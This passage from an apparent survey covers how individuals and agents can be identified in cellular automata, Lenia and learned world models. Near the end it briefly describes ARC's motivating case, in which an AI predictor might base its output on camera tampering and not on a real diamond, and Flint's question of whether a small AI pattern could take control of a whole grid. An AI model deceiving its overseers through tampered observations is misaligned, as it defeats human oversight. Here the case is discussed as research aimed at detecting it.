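Doubrovinski proves that even a complete record of a run can't always settle whether two copies are independent. For example, suppose two automata both have two bits in every cell. In one, nothing changes. In the other, the first bit stays where it is and the second bit moves one cell to the right at every tick. If both start with the same pattern written twice in the first bits and with all the second bits at zero, both grids stay frozen forever, and nobody can tell them apart by watching. But if an experimenter overwrites the left copy at random, some second bits become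 1, and in the second automaton these travel to the right copy.

A test must also measure how much of a change reaches other cells, not just which changes have an effect. In two other automata, every cell holds eight bits and patterns move right by one cell per tick, but one automaton passes on all eight bits while the other passes on only whether the number of ones is odd. With a suitable starting state, the two runs are identical, and a change to any region can affect exactly the same places in both. They differ only in how much of the change arrives.

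### Steps, transmission and lineages

Doubrovinski's measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest such program that receives y as input. Unlike entropy, this applies to a single object in a single run, without an ensemble. If a region at one tick continues a region at the tick before, the cost of the step is the information distance between their contents, given the rule and the time:

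```
cost of a step = max( K(new content | old content), K(old content | new content) )
```

The change score is high if the new content includes much that the old content doesn't determine, or if much of the old content has been lost. A chain of steps gets the score of its highest-scoring step, so the content can change completely over a long chain, as a body replaces its molecules, and the score stays low if each step changes only a few bits.

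Small changes from one tick to the next aren't enough to identify an object, because an empty window drifting across a blank grid also changes very little. Doubrovinski shows that chains of small changes run everywhere, including through empty space, if the starting pattern is simple, but are more restricted if it is complex. A random square of 100 by 100 cells contains about 10,000 bits, so a chain that changes by at most 100 bits per tick needs roughly 100 ticks to get from that square to empty space.

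Two further conditions rely on intervention. An experimenter overwrites a region with every possible filling in turn, leaves the rest of the grid unchanged, and lets the automaton run. For a threshold of k bits:

- The region transmits to a later region if, for at least three quarters of the fillings, the later content determines the filling with at most k extra bits. A program of at most k bits must also be able to locate the later region from the initial situation. Otherwise, cells picked one by one from all over the grid would qualify.
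- The region is separated from a later region if, for at least three quarters of the fillings, the later content carries at most k bits of information about the filling.

A lineage is a chain of low-penalty steps in which every region transmits to all later ones. Two lineages belong to the same individual at a given tick if changes can pass between them, directly or through other lineages, at that tick or later. Linking the individuals at successive ticks gives a genealogy in which one individual can split into several and several can merge into one. If separated lineages exchange information again, as bacteria do when they swap genes, the genealogy contains a loop.

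Doubrovinski illustrates this with the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one at a time while somebody stores the old ones and builds a second ship from them. Before the replacement, a change to the ship would show up in both later ships, so there is one individual. Afterwards, a change to the stored planks or the repaired hull would show up in only one of the ships, so there are two individuals, and there is no further answer to which is the original.

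The definition fits small patterns in the Game of Life much less well. On a blank grid, every filling of a two-by-two square leads to either a block or nothing, so we can infer very little about the original filling from the later square. The block repairs itself by erasing changes that a lineage would have to carry forward. Very few fillings of a glider's three-by-three square are gliders, so a condition on three quarters of all fillings mostly tests what happens to random debris. Doubrovinski doesn't apply the definition to either pattern, and his one detailed example is the parity rule.

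### Four individuals under the parity rule

Doubrovinski starts with any pattern inside a square of side q on an otherwise blank grid, and follows four windows of the same size that leave the square at the speed of light, one in each direction: left, right, up and down.

Each window always contains enough information to reconstruct the whole original pattern. In the window moving right, the outermost column is a copy of the original's outermost column, because nothing else can affect it in time. The window's second column depends only on the original's first two columns, and the first is already known, so the second can be worked out too, and so on inwards. From tick q onwards, a change to one window can never reach another, because all four are moving apart at the maximum speed. The original has therefore split into four individuals by tick q.

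For a three-by-three square containing a glider shape, the split is complete by tick 3. Each window contains an exact copy of the shape at tick 4 and at every later power of two, and generally holds a scrambled version in between. For a square of side q, the count of four holds for every threshold k from a fixed constant up to about q² bits, and Doubrovinski takes the width of this range as a measure of how robust the split is. The range is about 10,000 bits for a square of side 100. For the three-by-three square, the upper limit is only nine bits, so the unspecified constants could easily leave no threshold that works.

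The count also depends on following those four windows. Doubrovinski conjectures, but has not proved, that searching all possible regions would also find exactly four individuals. For a four-by-four square, he found 16 windows at ticks 12 and 20 that each determine the original. At ticks that are sufficiently large powers of two, however, every connected region that qualifies as a descendant and is close to the minimum size overlaps exactly one of the four windows.

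Connectedness is needed to rule out what Doubrovinski calls chimeras. A chimera combines half of the right-hand window with the complementary half of the left-hand one. It has the right number of cells and determines the original perfectly. It resembles Biehl's example of half a glider together with half a block, except that a measure of information would accept the chimera.

The theorem holds for every starting pattern, so even a blank square "splits" into four individuals. Beer's process networks have the opposite problem and find no individuals under the parity rule. Doubrovinski proves that the rule has no preferred individuals, because the effect of a change doesn't depend on what else is on the grid. Every window of a given shape therefore behaves the same way in every run.

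He tried to pick out windows with a test of autonomy, an interventional counterpart of a Markov blanket. A window passes if changes inside it carry over in full to a later window, while changes to the cells around it have almost no effect there. For a four-by-four square surrounded by a ring one cell wide, changes to the ring had no effect on the right-hand window at ticks 8, 16, 24 and 32. At other ticks, up to 12 of the window's 16 bits depended on the ring.

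### The missing membrane

Preferred individuals require a rule that allows boundaries, and Doubrovinski explains why two simple ways of adding a membrane fail. If the membrane is a state that cells can take, the experimenter's random fillings overwrite it too and almost always open it. If the membrane consists of special cells that never change and never influence anything, it can't be opened, but the region it encloses is a disconnected piece of the grid. The test would then succeed using only the list of which cells affect which, without any information about the pattern.

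A useful example needs a membrane that is a state and repairs itself after a disturbance, erasing changes made to it while the region inside carries its own changes forward. Doubrovinski leaves open the problems of constructing a rule that produces such a membrane and proving that the autonomy test selects only the enclosed regions. The ring of links in the 1974 automaton is the right kind of membrane, but the automaton's elements move at random, while his framework assumes a deterministic rule.

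### How the definition compares

Doubrovinski compares his definition with several others, including Krakauer's measures, the 2014 version of integrated information theory and Beer's autopoietic analysis of the Game of Life. He calls the entries for the other approaches provisional and puts a question mark where he could not determine the answer.

| Condition | Information and intervention | Krakauer's measures | Integrated information theory | Autopoiesis |
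|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells exact copies apart | Yes | ? | Yes | ? |
| Allows complete turnover of content | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Represents fission and fusion | Yes | No | No | ? |
| Applies to a single run | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Finds regions without being given them | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

He chose the conditions that his own definition was designed to meet, so the unbroken first column is unsurprising. Some of the other entries are disputable. Two distant gliders give two unconnected process graphs, so autopoiesis arguably does tell copies apart. It is less clear whether autopoiesis finds regions on its own, since Gaul concluded that an observer must recognise a block before analysing it. Doubrovinski's "yes" in the same row refers to a nested collection of all possible windows, not a list of individuals. The table also has no row for distinguishing an object from empty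 space, which his definition fails to do under the parity rule.

According to the paper's declaration, Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, formulated the definitions, proved the results, ran the computations and wrote the text. Doubrovinski proposed tracing descendants using information, suggested several of the main analogies, and directed the revisions.

The resulting definition cannot yet serve as a detector, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Doubrovinski shows that counting can replace part of this calculation. Apart from the information needed to locate the later region, transmission and separation depend, up to constants, on how many fillings lead to the same later content. Counting them takes only 512 trial runs for a nine-cell region, but each additional cell doubles the number. Under the parity rule, a matrix calculation avoids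 the trial runs. Measuring the information needed for each step and for locating a region still requires Kolmogorov complexity, which a compression program can only bound from above.

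## When a persistent pattern counts as an agent

A block in the Game of Life persists but does nothing. As Gaul points out, it can survive an encounter with its surroundings only by staying exactly as it is. A glider moves, but on empty ground it repeats the same four-tick cycle forever, and it changes course only when nearby live cells disturb it. Both have a claim to be individuals, but the literature that Biehl follows also requires an agent to act, perceive and pursue goals. Four accounts turn some of these requirements into tests, which give different results for these two patterns.

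### Acting when the rule decides everything

Philosophers often distinguish an action from a mere event by saying that somebody makes the action happen. In a cellular automaton, the rule and the starting state fix every cell at every time step, so no pattern can make anything happen that wouldn't have happened anyway. Biehl and Polani therefore use a weaker criterion, under which an action is an event that nobody in the surroundings could have predicted from the state of those surroundings. This fits the way people talk about a sunrise, which they don't call an action because they understand it and can predict it.

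The definition compares possible runs. It starts from a list of individuals, which any criterion may supply, such as closure or local integration. One of them acts at tick t if another possible run contains a second individual such that:

- at tick t, both occupy the same cells;
- at tick t, every other cell has the same state in both runs;
- at tick t + 1, the two individuals differ, in the cells they occupy or in the states of those cells.

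In a deterministic automaton, identical grids have identical futures, so the two runs must already differ inside the individual at tick t. The unpredictable part of the future comes from the individual's internal state.

Two gliders can occupy the same three-by-three square, differ in only two cells, and move in different directions. On an otherwise blank grid, their surroundings are identical, so the difference in direction comes from the gliders themselves, and each glider's movement counts as an action.

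The block also passes, but for a weaker reason. In the ensemble where half of all runs contain a block, both the block and the blank spot count as individuals under local integration. They occupy the same four cells, both are surrounded by dead cells, and they still differ at the next tick, so the block counts as acting just by remaining a block. Biehl found the same thing in his toy system of two cells that never change, where a cell that stays live counts as acting because a cell that stays dead could have been there instead.

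Perception is a more discriminating criterion. Biehl and Polani count every effect of the surroundings on an individual as perception. They fix the individual's past up to tick t and collect all the individuals that share this past and still exist at the next tick. Two surroundings are the same perception if they give the possible next forms the same probabilities. For the glider, this generalises the classes of disturbance that Beer worked out, so a wedge has four perceptions. A block has only one, because every surrounding it survives leads to the same block.

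In the usual model of an agent, which has a memory M and an environment E, actions in this sense exist exactly when

```
H(M at t+1 | E at t) > 0
```

that is, when the state of the environment leaves some uncertainty about the agent's next state. With n alternative actions, the uncertainty can be at most log₂ n bits. The same quantity is part of Bertschinger's measure of autonomy, where it expresses that the environment doesn't determine the agent.

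Noise makes the definition harder to defend. In Biehl's toy system, two individuals can be identical at one tick, in identical surroundings, and differ at the next through noise alone, and the definition counts this as an action. Biehl and Polani had expected the choice of individuals, or a later definition of goals, to rule out such cases, but choosing individuals by local integration did not rule out this one. Biehl considers tightening the definition of action, tightening the definition of an individual, and accepting random events as a primitive kind of action, but finds all three problematic.

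Perception is also uniquely defined only if two different individuals with the same past can never both occur in the same run, and the overlapping individuals that local integration finds violate this condition. Biehl avoided this problem by choosing pairs of mutually exclusive individuals by hand. In one pair, the individual starts in one cell, continues in the other, and perceives the other cell's initial state. One initial state leads to one of the pair's two possible futures with a probability of about 99%, and the opposite state leads to the other future with about the same probability. Pairing the individual with a different partner gave slightly different probabilities, so the perception depended on the choice of partner.

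None of this involves goals, which Biehl leaves to future work. The two unchanging cells act without perceiving anything, so an action in this sense need not be a response to the world.

### Information that a system needs in order to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, start from survival. A system may be correlated with its environment in many ways, and most of the correlations may make no difference to it. They call the part that the system needs in order to keep existing semantic information, and they measure it by intervention:

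1. Divide the world into a system and an environment, and choose a time span and a probability for each joint starting state.
2. Choose a viability function, a number that expresses how far the system still exists at the end of the time span.
3. Scramble the starting states, so that each state of the system meets an environment drawn independently of it. The resulting loss of viability is the value of the information.
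4. Try partial scrambles, which erase only some distinctions between environments. The smallest amount of mutual information that a scramble can keep without changing viability is the amount of semantic information.

Swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them crumble any faster over a year. Moving a hurricane to another patch of warm ocean under cool air leaves it about as likely to last the next hour. But a bird that remembers where it hid food will probably not find it if moved to a different forest, and is more likely to die within the year, so only the bird's information has a high value for survival.

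Kolchinsky and Wolpert also analyzed a small model in which food lies in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is, so it has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. It can eat any food within one place of it, so a scramble that removes the distinction between the three middle places doesn't lower its viability. This leaves 1.37 bits of semantic information, about 60% of the total. Scrambling all the information lowers viability by about 22 bits over five steps, because an agent that doesn't eat enters a disordered "death" state from which it almost never returns.

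A second version of the measure scrambles the information that flows into the system during the run, rather than the starting states. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applies it to a simulated forager. Scrambling what the forager senses has little effect on its survival up to a threshold, beyond which survival drops sharply. The threshold appears whether the forager moves in straight lines, wanders at random, or alternates between the two.

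The two versions give different results for the block. Suppose a spot holds a block in half of all runs, always in quiet surroundings. In the other half the spot is blank, and nearby debris would destroy any block there, leaving the spot empty. The spot and its surroundings share 1 bit of information. Scrambling puts half of the blocks next to debris, which destroys them, so the probability of finding a block at the end falls from 1/2 to 1/4. By the first version, the block has 1 bit of semantic information about its surroundings, although it never uses it. The second version gives 0 bits because, in the original runs, knowing the surroundings adds nothing to a prediction of the spot's next state, so there is no incoming information for scrambling to remove.

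The choice of viability function matters even more. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use negative entropy, because a living thing occupies a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its matter and can't stay there if its entropy is high. But in the block example, the entropy of the spot falls from 1 bit to 0.81 bits when the extra blocks vanish, so destroying blocks seems to improve viability. They acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being alive, and that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They also mention using the probability that the system is still in one of its viable states, which requires a list of those states. Beer has compiled such a list for a glider, but compiling one for a bacterium isn't feasible.

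The scientist also chooses the boundary between system and environment. This boundary stays fixed during the run, so a glider would soon move outside it. To identify agents automatically, Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the boundary, time span and starting probabilities that give the most semantic information. The block's stored 1 bit suggests a problem with this method, since a high value may reflect only that the block exists where nothing could destroy it.

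### Regulating the distance from one's own limits

A bacterium that swims towards sugar before it starves seems to do more than survive. In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist in the enactive tradition, proposed that self-production isn't enough for this and added a second condition, adaptivity. In the definition Gaul quotes, an adaptive system near the boundary of its viability can distinguish tendencies that lead towards the boundary from those that lead away, and turn the first kind into the second.

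Adaptivity was meant to explain how a living system can fare better or worse while alive, as in illness or fatigue. It was also meant to distinguish agents, which modulate their own interactions with the environment, from systems that the environment merely acts on.

Gaul argues that the idea fails when the limits follow from the system's own organisation, as they do in his work with Beer. His first argument is that a glider can't sense its limits. His second, more general argument is that the viability region already accounts for everything the system can do, including anything one might call regulation. In Gaul's words, an adaptive system "is in an adaptive trajectory from the start". It makes sense to say that a system changes its fate only if one first splits it into a regulator and a regulated part and computes the limits of the regulated part alone. The observer introduces this split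 to explain the system, and nothing in the organisation corresponds to it.

This leaves adaptivity as a kind of behaviour, in which a system avoids situations that an observer judges would otherwise have destroyed it. Distance from the boundary is then just the time the system has left. Gaul grounds good and bad in behaviour too. On his account, low nutrient levels are bad for a bacterium because it avoids them, and injury is bad for us because we avoid it. He concedes that self-production alone can't explain the difference between a bacterium that soaks up nearby food and one that searches for it. He tentatively proposes sensitivity to internal state instead. *E. coli* can switch between swimming straight and tumbling in response to an internal change, while an immobile bacterium can't. He adds that this proposal still needs a rigorous account of what a mode of interaction is.

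The argument is convincing against the claim that a glider senses its limits, but less so against regulation in general. It shows that a whole system can't depart from what its organisation allows, which is true of every deterministic system, including people. Calling a system adaptive can still be a claim about what would happen if an experimenter disabled one part. For example, scrambling a bird's memory tells us something about the bird, even though the bird was always going to find the food with its memory intact.

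### Behaviour that a goal predicts better than a mechanism

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats agency as a matter of how an observer explains a system. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can explain the same system by its physical workings or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and that one explanation often works better than the other. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For a network that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

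To make this precise, they compare two predictors of a system's outputs. One averages over many devices, which map inputs directly to outputs. The other averages over many goals, and for each goal predicts that the system will usually choose a best action. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

```
P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | goals) / [ P(behaviour | goals) + P(behaviour | devices) ]
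```

Their test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. A device chooses the triangle's next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it, which makes 24 situations and 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, possible devices. There are only four goals, one for each balloon. The experimenters moved the triangle by hand and calculated how surprising each path was under the two explanations. The scores are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation.

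| Path | Devices | Goals | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

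The fifth result depends on a model of goals that allows the system to change goals. Without this, the goal score is 92.1, and the device explanation scores better. In the last row, neither explanation fits. Predicting each of 100 moves with a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, which is better than both, so the 92% reflects only a forced choice between two bad explanations.

The answer also depends heavily on the list of goals. For example, an object might move 100 steps in one direction along an empty corridor, much as a glider crosses a blank grid, though a glider moves diagonally. If one of the four balloons is straight ahead, the formulas of Orseau and colleagues give a score of about 6.0 for goals and 12.1 for devices, and classify the object as an agent with a probability of over 99%. If no balloon is ahead, they classify it as a device, even though it moves in the same way.

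Widening both lists to all possible programs brings a different problem. Any agent can also be described as a device that contains a goal and a planning procedure, and this takes only a fixed number of extra bits, however long one watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But the goals may then explain everything too well, because their planning time is not penalised, so the researchers have to handicap the goals too.

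Under this method, whether a pattern counts as an agent is admittedly relative to the observer. For somebody who can simulate the Game of Life exactly, the rule predicts every pattern perfectly, so assuming that a pattern has a goal doesn't improve the predictions. The method also assumes that the system, its inputs and its outputs are already known, so it can classify a glider only after another criterion has identified it. It relies only on observation, whereas causal methods for discovering agents also test whether behaviour changes when its consequences do.

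### Lenia creatures among obstacles

Researchers have studied behaviour more directly in Lenia, whose soft-edged patterns can absorb disturbances that would destroy a glider. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for rules that produce moving patterns that survive obstacles. The method combined a search for varied behaviour with gradually harder tasks and small parameter adjustments towards a target. The resulting patterns keep their shape and keep moving among obstacles, and they also withstand some disturbances absent from the search.

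Because the search rewarded survival among obstacles, some philosophers would say the patterns' responses have a purpose. On their view, a frog's tongue-flick is about flies because the reflex spread by helping frogs catch them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject this as a general criterion because it makes meaning depend on a system's history, even though two systems with different histories could be identical now.

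Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, tested four moving creatures from Bert Chan's original Lenia catalogue, which nobody had selected for the task. Instead of solid obstacles, they used masks, regions of the grid that other cells can't read. The modified rule leaves the masked cells out of each cell's neighbourhood average:

```
average = (weighted sum of the visible cells) / (total weight of the visible cells)
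```

They placed each creature at the centre of ten environments, facing each of 360 directions, and ran each of these 3,600 setups for 2,000 steps. To decide whether a creature had survived, they sorted the values of its live cells and compared them with a typical profile taken from 5,400 undisturbed snapshots. The comparison ignores position and direction. They counted a creature as recovered once its average distance from the profile over five steps was within the range seen in the snapshots. In a second experiment, they put a permanent three-by-three mask on each live cell of the creature in turn.

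| Creature | Among masked regions | With a small mask on its body |
|---|---|---|
| O2u (called Orbium) | Turns away early; survives longest on average | Dies if the mask is at the middle of its front edge or in its core |
| K4s | Skirts the edge, or collapses and sets off in the opposite direction | Has a few lethal spots behind the ones that make it turn |
| K6s | Travels along the edge, often partly covered | Never dies, though some masks make it change form or grow without limit |
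| S1s | Dies on contact | Dies if the mask is almost anywhere along its front |

Three of the four creatures tended to turn away from masked regions, which Cool and colleagues call agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown. A mask on the right flank made a creature turn left, and a mask on the left flank made it turn right. The spots where masking caused the largest turns were next to those where it killed the creature, and large turns occurred only when the creature was badly distorted and took a long time to recover.

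Their explanation is that Lenia's rule treats all directions alike, so a creature can recover its shape while facing a new way. A disturbance can therefore permanently change a creature's heading without destroying the creature. S1s could also turn this way, but disturbances tend to kill it first.

The experiment does not fully support the name. A mask changes how nearby cells grow as well as hiding things, so the creatures may be responding to the physical disturbance, and the study used only one kind of mask. A comparison with obstacles that disturb growth but hide nothing would help separate the two effects. The turns are also easy to describe as a reaction to whatever is on one side, much like those of the triangle that turns at walls, which Orseau and colleagues classify as a device.

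The results are mixed evidence for adaptivity. Each cell's update depends on cells some distance away, so Orbium starts to turn before its body reaches the mask, which resembles regulation. But the largest turns come when a creature is already close to destruction, so it doesn't keep a safe distance from its limits.

Cool and colleagues suggest that the creature's goal might be its own shape. They follow Francis Heylighen's proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that it returns to the same state after disturbances. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* draws on a similar idea from the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint, who defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances.

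The block shows how little this requires. Only five of the 16 ways to fill a two-by-two square lead to a block, and the other 11 die out, so by this count empty space reaches its goal from more starting points than the block does. Heylighen excludes simple cases, such as a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl, by requiring a system to be far from thermal equilibrium, but Lenia and the Game of Life have no energy. Cool and colleagues would prefer a scale based on the variety of states a system can recover to, with the ball at the bottom, but they haven't yet defined one.

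### Could a small region control the whole grid?

These tests all concern what a pattern does for itself. Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, asked how far a pattern's influence could reach. The example is a Game of Life grid of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. Someone sets the cells in a corner region of 10²⁰ by 10²⁰, which is 10⁻²⁰ of the whole grid, and all the other cells start at random. The question is whether they can choose the corner so that the whole grid looks like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ ticks.

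Flint thought that a small Game of Life pattern could plausibly control a much larger region of the grid if it were an AI built out of cells, with sensors, hypotheses about the rest of the grid and a plan. He then proposed a stronger claim, the AI hypothesis, that any pattern that gains such control does so essentially by being an AI.

Commenters found that no pattern in the corner can succeed every time. Richard Kennaway pointed out that the opposite corner might happen to contain the same pattern, rotated by half a turn, with nothing in between. The grid would then stay symmetric under a half turn forever, so it could never become a smiley face, which doesn't have that symmetry. Flint changed the requirement to success in at least 99% of random grids.

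The main difficulty is debris rather than rival agents. Oscar Cunningham, another commenter, estimated that a random field probably contains a given pattern of n cells if its area exceeds 2ⁿ. Flint's grid has 10⁶⁰ cells, so n is about 199, enough for a 14 by 14 square, which is surely too small for a competing AI. The random region would instead settle into what enthusiasts call ash, a scattering of blocks, blinkers and other small patterns. The controller has to clear it away without making more.

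Cunningham fired gliders at ash along 20 adjacent lanes, hoping to carve a path. Another commenter, who had done the same with glider guns, recognised his result as a growing "stalagmite of ash". Cunningham also warned that some still patterns absorb streams of gliders, so removing one could release a stream at the controller. But Dave Greene said later experiments, up to October 2021, had made a workable clearing mechanism look much more likely. He thought a very slow builder might succeed more than 99% of the time.

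If so, the builder might not need to be intelligent. The commenter itaibn0 argued that ash is much the same everywhere, so one fixed strategy should work across the grid. Inventing the strategy might take great intelligence, but the pattern could carry it out mechanically. Flint answered that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet a small device that rearranged the cosmos would seem to need something like an AI. The reply was that our universe is uniform only on the largest scales. From raindrops to planets, it varies so much that intelligence is useful, while the Game of Life has little structure at scales between small debris and a uniform field.

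This is a serious objection to the AI hypothesis, and it matters for the other criteria too. A machine that clears ash by a fixed routine could reshape almost the entire grid while responding to very few differences in its surroundings. The label mattered less to Flint, who said he was interested in intelligence mainly because it can steer the future and would rather study simpler machines if they could do the same.

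The researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the answer would carry over to physics. In the Game of Life, many different grids lead to the same later grid, so a controller can erase disorder. The known laws of physics are reversible at the lowest level, so different starting states always lead to different later ones. No controller could therefore make almost all random starts end in the same small set of smiley faces. A controller in such a world can tidy one region only by moving the disorder elsewhere.

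## Whether these methods could find agents in learned world models

Every method so far starts from a grid whose cells and rule are explicitly specified. A learned world model, a neural network trained to predict how an environment will develop, comes with neither. In reinforcement learning, a program that learns by trial and error can use such a network to try out moves before making them. In computer vision, "world model" often means a generator of consistent video or 3D scenes, according to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026). A network that accurately predicts an environment containing players or animals must somehow predict what they do. Whether it represents each of them separately, and where, is a harder version of the question about gliders.

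In IRIS, a world model for Atari games, latent variables take the place of the grid. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens, each one of 512 codes, and a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) predicts the tokens of the next image. Inside the transformer, each token is a list of 256 numbers, the latent variables, that ten layers modify in turn. Nobody gave these numbers a meaning, and information about one object may be spread over many of them. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) notes that the states of Dreamer, a model that learns compact states for planning, also need not have any causal or semantic interpretation. *ConwayNet* (2026) points out that an automaton applies one rule at every step, while each layer of a network applies its own learned map.

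### What the methods need and what a network supplies

Between them, the methods need a known rule, variables specified in advance, an ensemble, interventions and exhaustive search. A network meets some of these requirements better than others.

A learned world model such as IRIS supplies a rule, because its weights determine every prediction, but the rule isn't local. Beer could draw the glider's process graph because a Game of Life cell depends on only nine cells, which have 512 configurations. A token in IRIS can depend on all 16 tokens of the previous image, which have 512¹⁶, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible combinations.

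The choice of variables is a bigger problem. A measure of integration compares parts of a system, and a network's units may be the wrong parts. Suppose an environment contains two independent quantities, x with a variance of 4 and y with a variance of 1. A network that stores (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 has the same information as one that stores x and y, and can predict equally well. But its two stored numbers have a correlation of 0.6 and, if x and y are normally distributed, share 0.32 bits, entirely because of how the network stores the quantities.

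Ensembles are easy to build because a learned world model can be sampled as many times as needed. IRIS also gives a probability for each of the 512 codes, so one can calculate a token's surprise without counting how often it occurs. However, these probabilities come from the network and may differ from the environment's. The choice of starting images also matters, just as the choice of starting grids does in an automaton.

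Interventions are easy too, since a researcher can set any latent variable by hand, but choosing sensible values is difficult. In the Game of Life, every filling of a three-by-three square is a legal state, whereas a random list of 256 numbers is almost certainly a state the network never produces. Doubrovinski's test, which overwrites a region with every possible filling, would here mostly measure how the network responds to unrealistic values. Copying the values from another run avoids this problem.

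Exhaustive search is not feasible in a learned world model. Beer tested all 16.8 million possible surroundings of a glider, and Balduzzi's 25 cells can be split in two in about as many ways. But the 256 numbers for a single token in a single layer can be split in two in about 6 × 10⁷⁶ ways.

Beck and Ramstead's blanket detection avoids most of these requirements, but it gives each measured element only one label at a time, and none of the labels fits a unit that mixes the positions of two players.

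### Networks that learn the Game of Life

Prediction errors matter for individuals because a single wrong cell can destroy a glider. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas counted an average of 32 single-cell flips that destroy one. If a network got each cell wrong independently once in 1,000 ticks, one of these flips would hit a lone glider in about 3% of ticks, so the glider would last around 31 ticks, long enough to travel eight cells.

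Early results suggested that even the rule was hard to learn. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, built a network with 25 weights that computes one tick exactly. They then trained 64 networks of the same design from random initial weights, showing each a million boards, and only three learned the rule. The networks had to be three times as wide before more than half succeeded. For three or more ticks at once, even networks 24 times as wide did not reach that success rate. When Springer and Kenyon took the initial weights of a network that had succeeded, flipped the sign of one, and trained it again, training failed about 20% of the time. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) also reported no success with the smallest design for three or more ticks.

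Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, traced the trouble with single ticks to the usual activation function, which each unit applies to its input and which never falls as the input rises. The Game of Life needs a response that rises at two or three live neighbours and falls again at four. With a quadratic function with trainable coefficients instead, a network with 34 trainable numbers learned the rule in all 128 training runs. Their validation boards included hand-picked gliders, oscillators and still lifes.

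Larger networks also predict single ticks well. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) reports that LifeGPT predicted the next state of 109 out of 110 unseen boards perfectly, and that AutomataGPT, trained on 100 different rules, reached 98.5% accuracy for one tick under rules it hadn't seen.

But accuracy over one tick is weak evidence of accuracy over long runs. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) showed networks eight frames of an automaton on an eight-by-eight grid with joined edges and had them generate the next eight. A run counted as correct only if all 512 predicted cells were right. A cell can be in 18 situations (live or dead, with zero to eight live neighbours), and a rule sets the outcome for each, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules. Guo and Liu kept half of these out of training.

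| Model | Game of Life, full runs correct | Unseen rules, full runs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100% | 18.9% |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 100% | 25.8% |
| The same transformer, with each cell's neighbourhood in the previous frame attached | 100% | 99.9% |
| Diffusion model generating all eight frames together | 24.9% | 0% |

The convolutional network got 96.3% of cells right under the unseen rules, which would look like success by the usual measure. Even with 99.9% accuracy per cell, independent errors would spoil two runs in five.

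Guo and Liu repaired each failure by changing how information moved through the model. A rule's effect on a cell appears one frame after its cause, so they attached the earlier neighbourhood to put cause and effect in the same place. They also had a deeper diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it gradually, finish each frame before starting the next. This raised its score on the Game of Life from 42.2% to 99.9% with the same weights. A network can now run the Game of Life exactly, at least on small grids, and can infer an unfamiliar rule from frames of it running.

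This success doesn't mean any part of the network corresponds to a glider. The hidden units in the smallest networks see only nine cells each, while a glider and its ring cover 22. Even a perfect copy of the rule doesn't make individuals easier to find.

### Finding gliders from two sensors

In *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022), Paul Christiano asked how to locate gliders in a model without first saying what a glider is. He founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe, and his question stands in for a practical one. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an AI system predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. People would like to know whether its prediction is based on the diamond staying there or on somebody tampering with the cameras.

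In the glider version, scientists see only two cells of a Game of Life grid, sensors A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor is live on 0.1% of ticks. If they were independent, A would be live and B would be live 100 ticks later 0.0001% of the time, but this happens 0.01% of the time. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B. They train a generative model on the readings, and it reproduces the 0.01% frequency. In ARC's example, the model happens to work by filling a grid at random with 10% of cells live and running the rule for 1,000 ticks.

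The proposal is to search for the reason why the model produces the correlation. ARC calls such a reason a heuristic argument. It resembles a proof, but it may treat events as independent until there is some reason not to. The simplest argument treats every cell as independent at every tick, and so predicts no correlation at all. A better one describes a sequence of events:

1. The five live cells of a glider heading from A to B appear in the starting grid, with a probability of about 0.004% per position.
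2. Nothing gets in the glider's way.
3. The rule then carries it through A and, 100 ticks later, through B.

The 0.004% figure comes from four suitable shapes, each made of five live cells, where each cell has a one-in-ten chance of being live. It ignores the requirement that the surrounding cells be dead. Requiring Beer's ring of 17 dead cells would lower the figure to about 0.0007%, so the argument is only a rough start, as ARC acknowledges.

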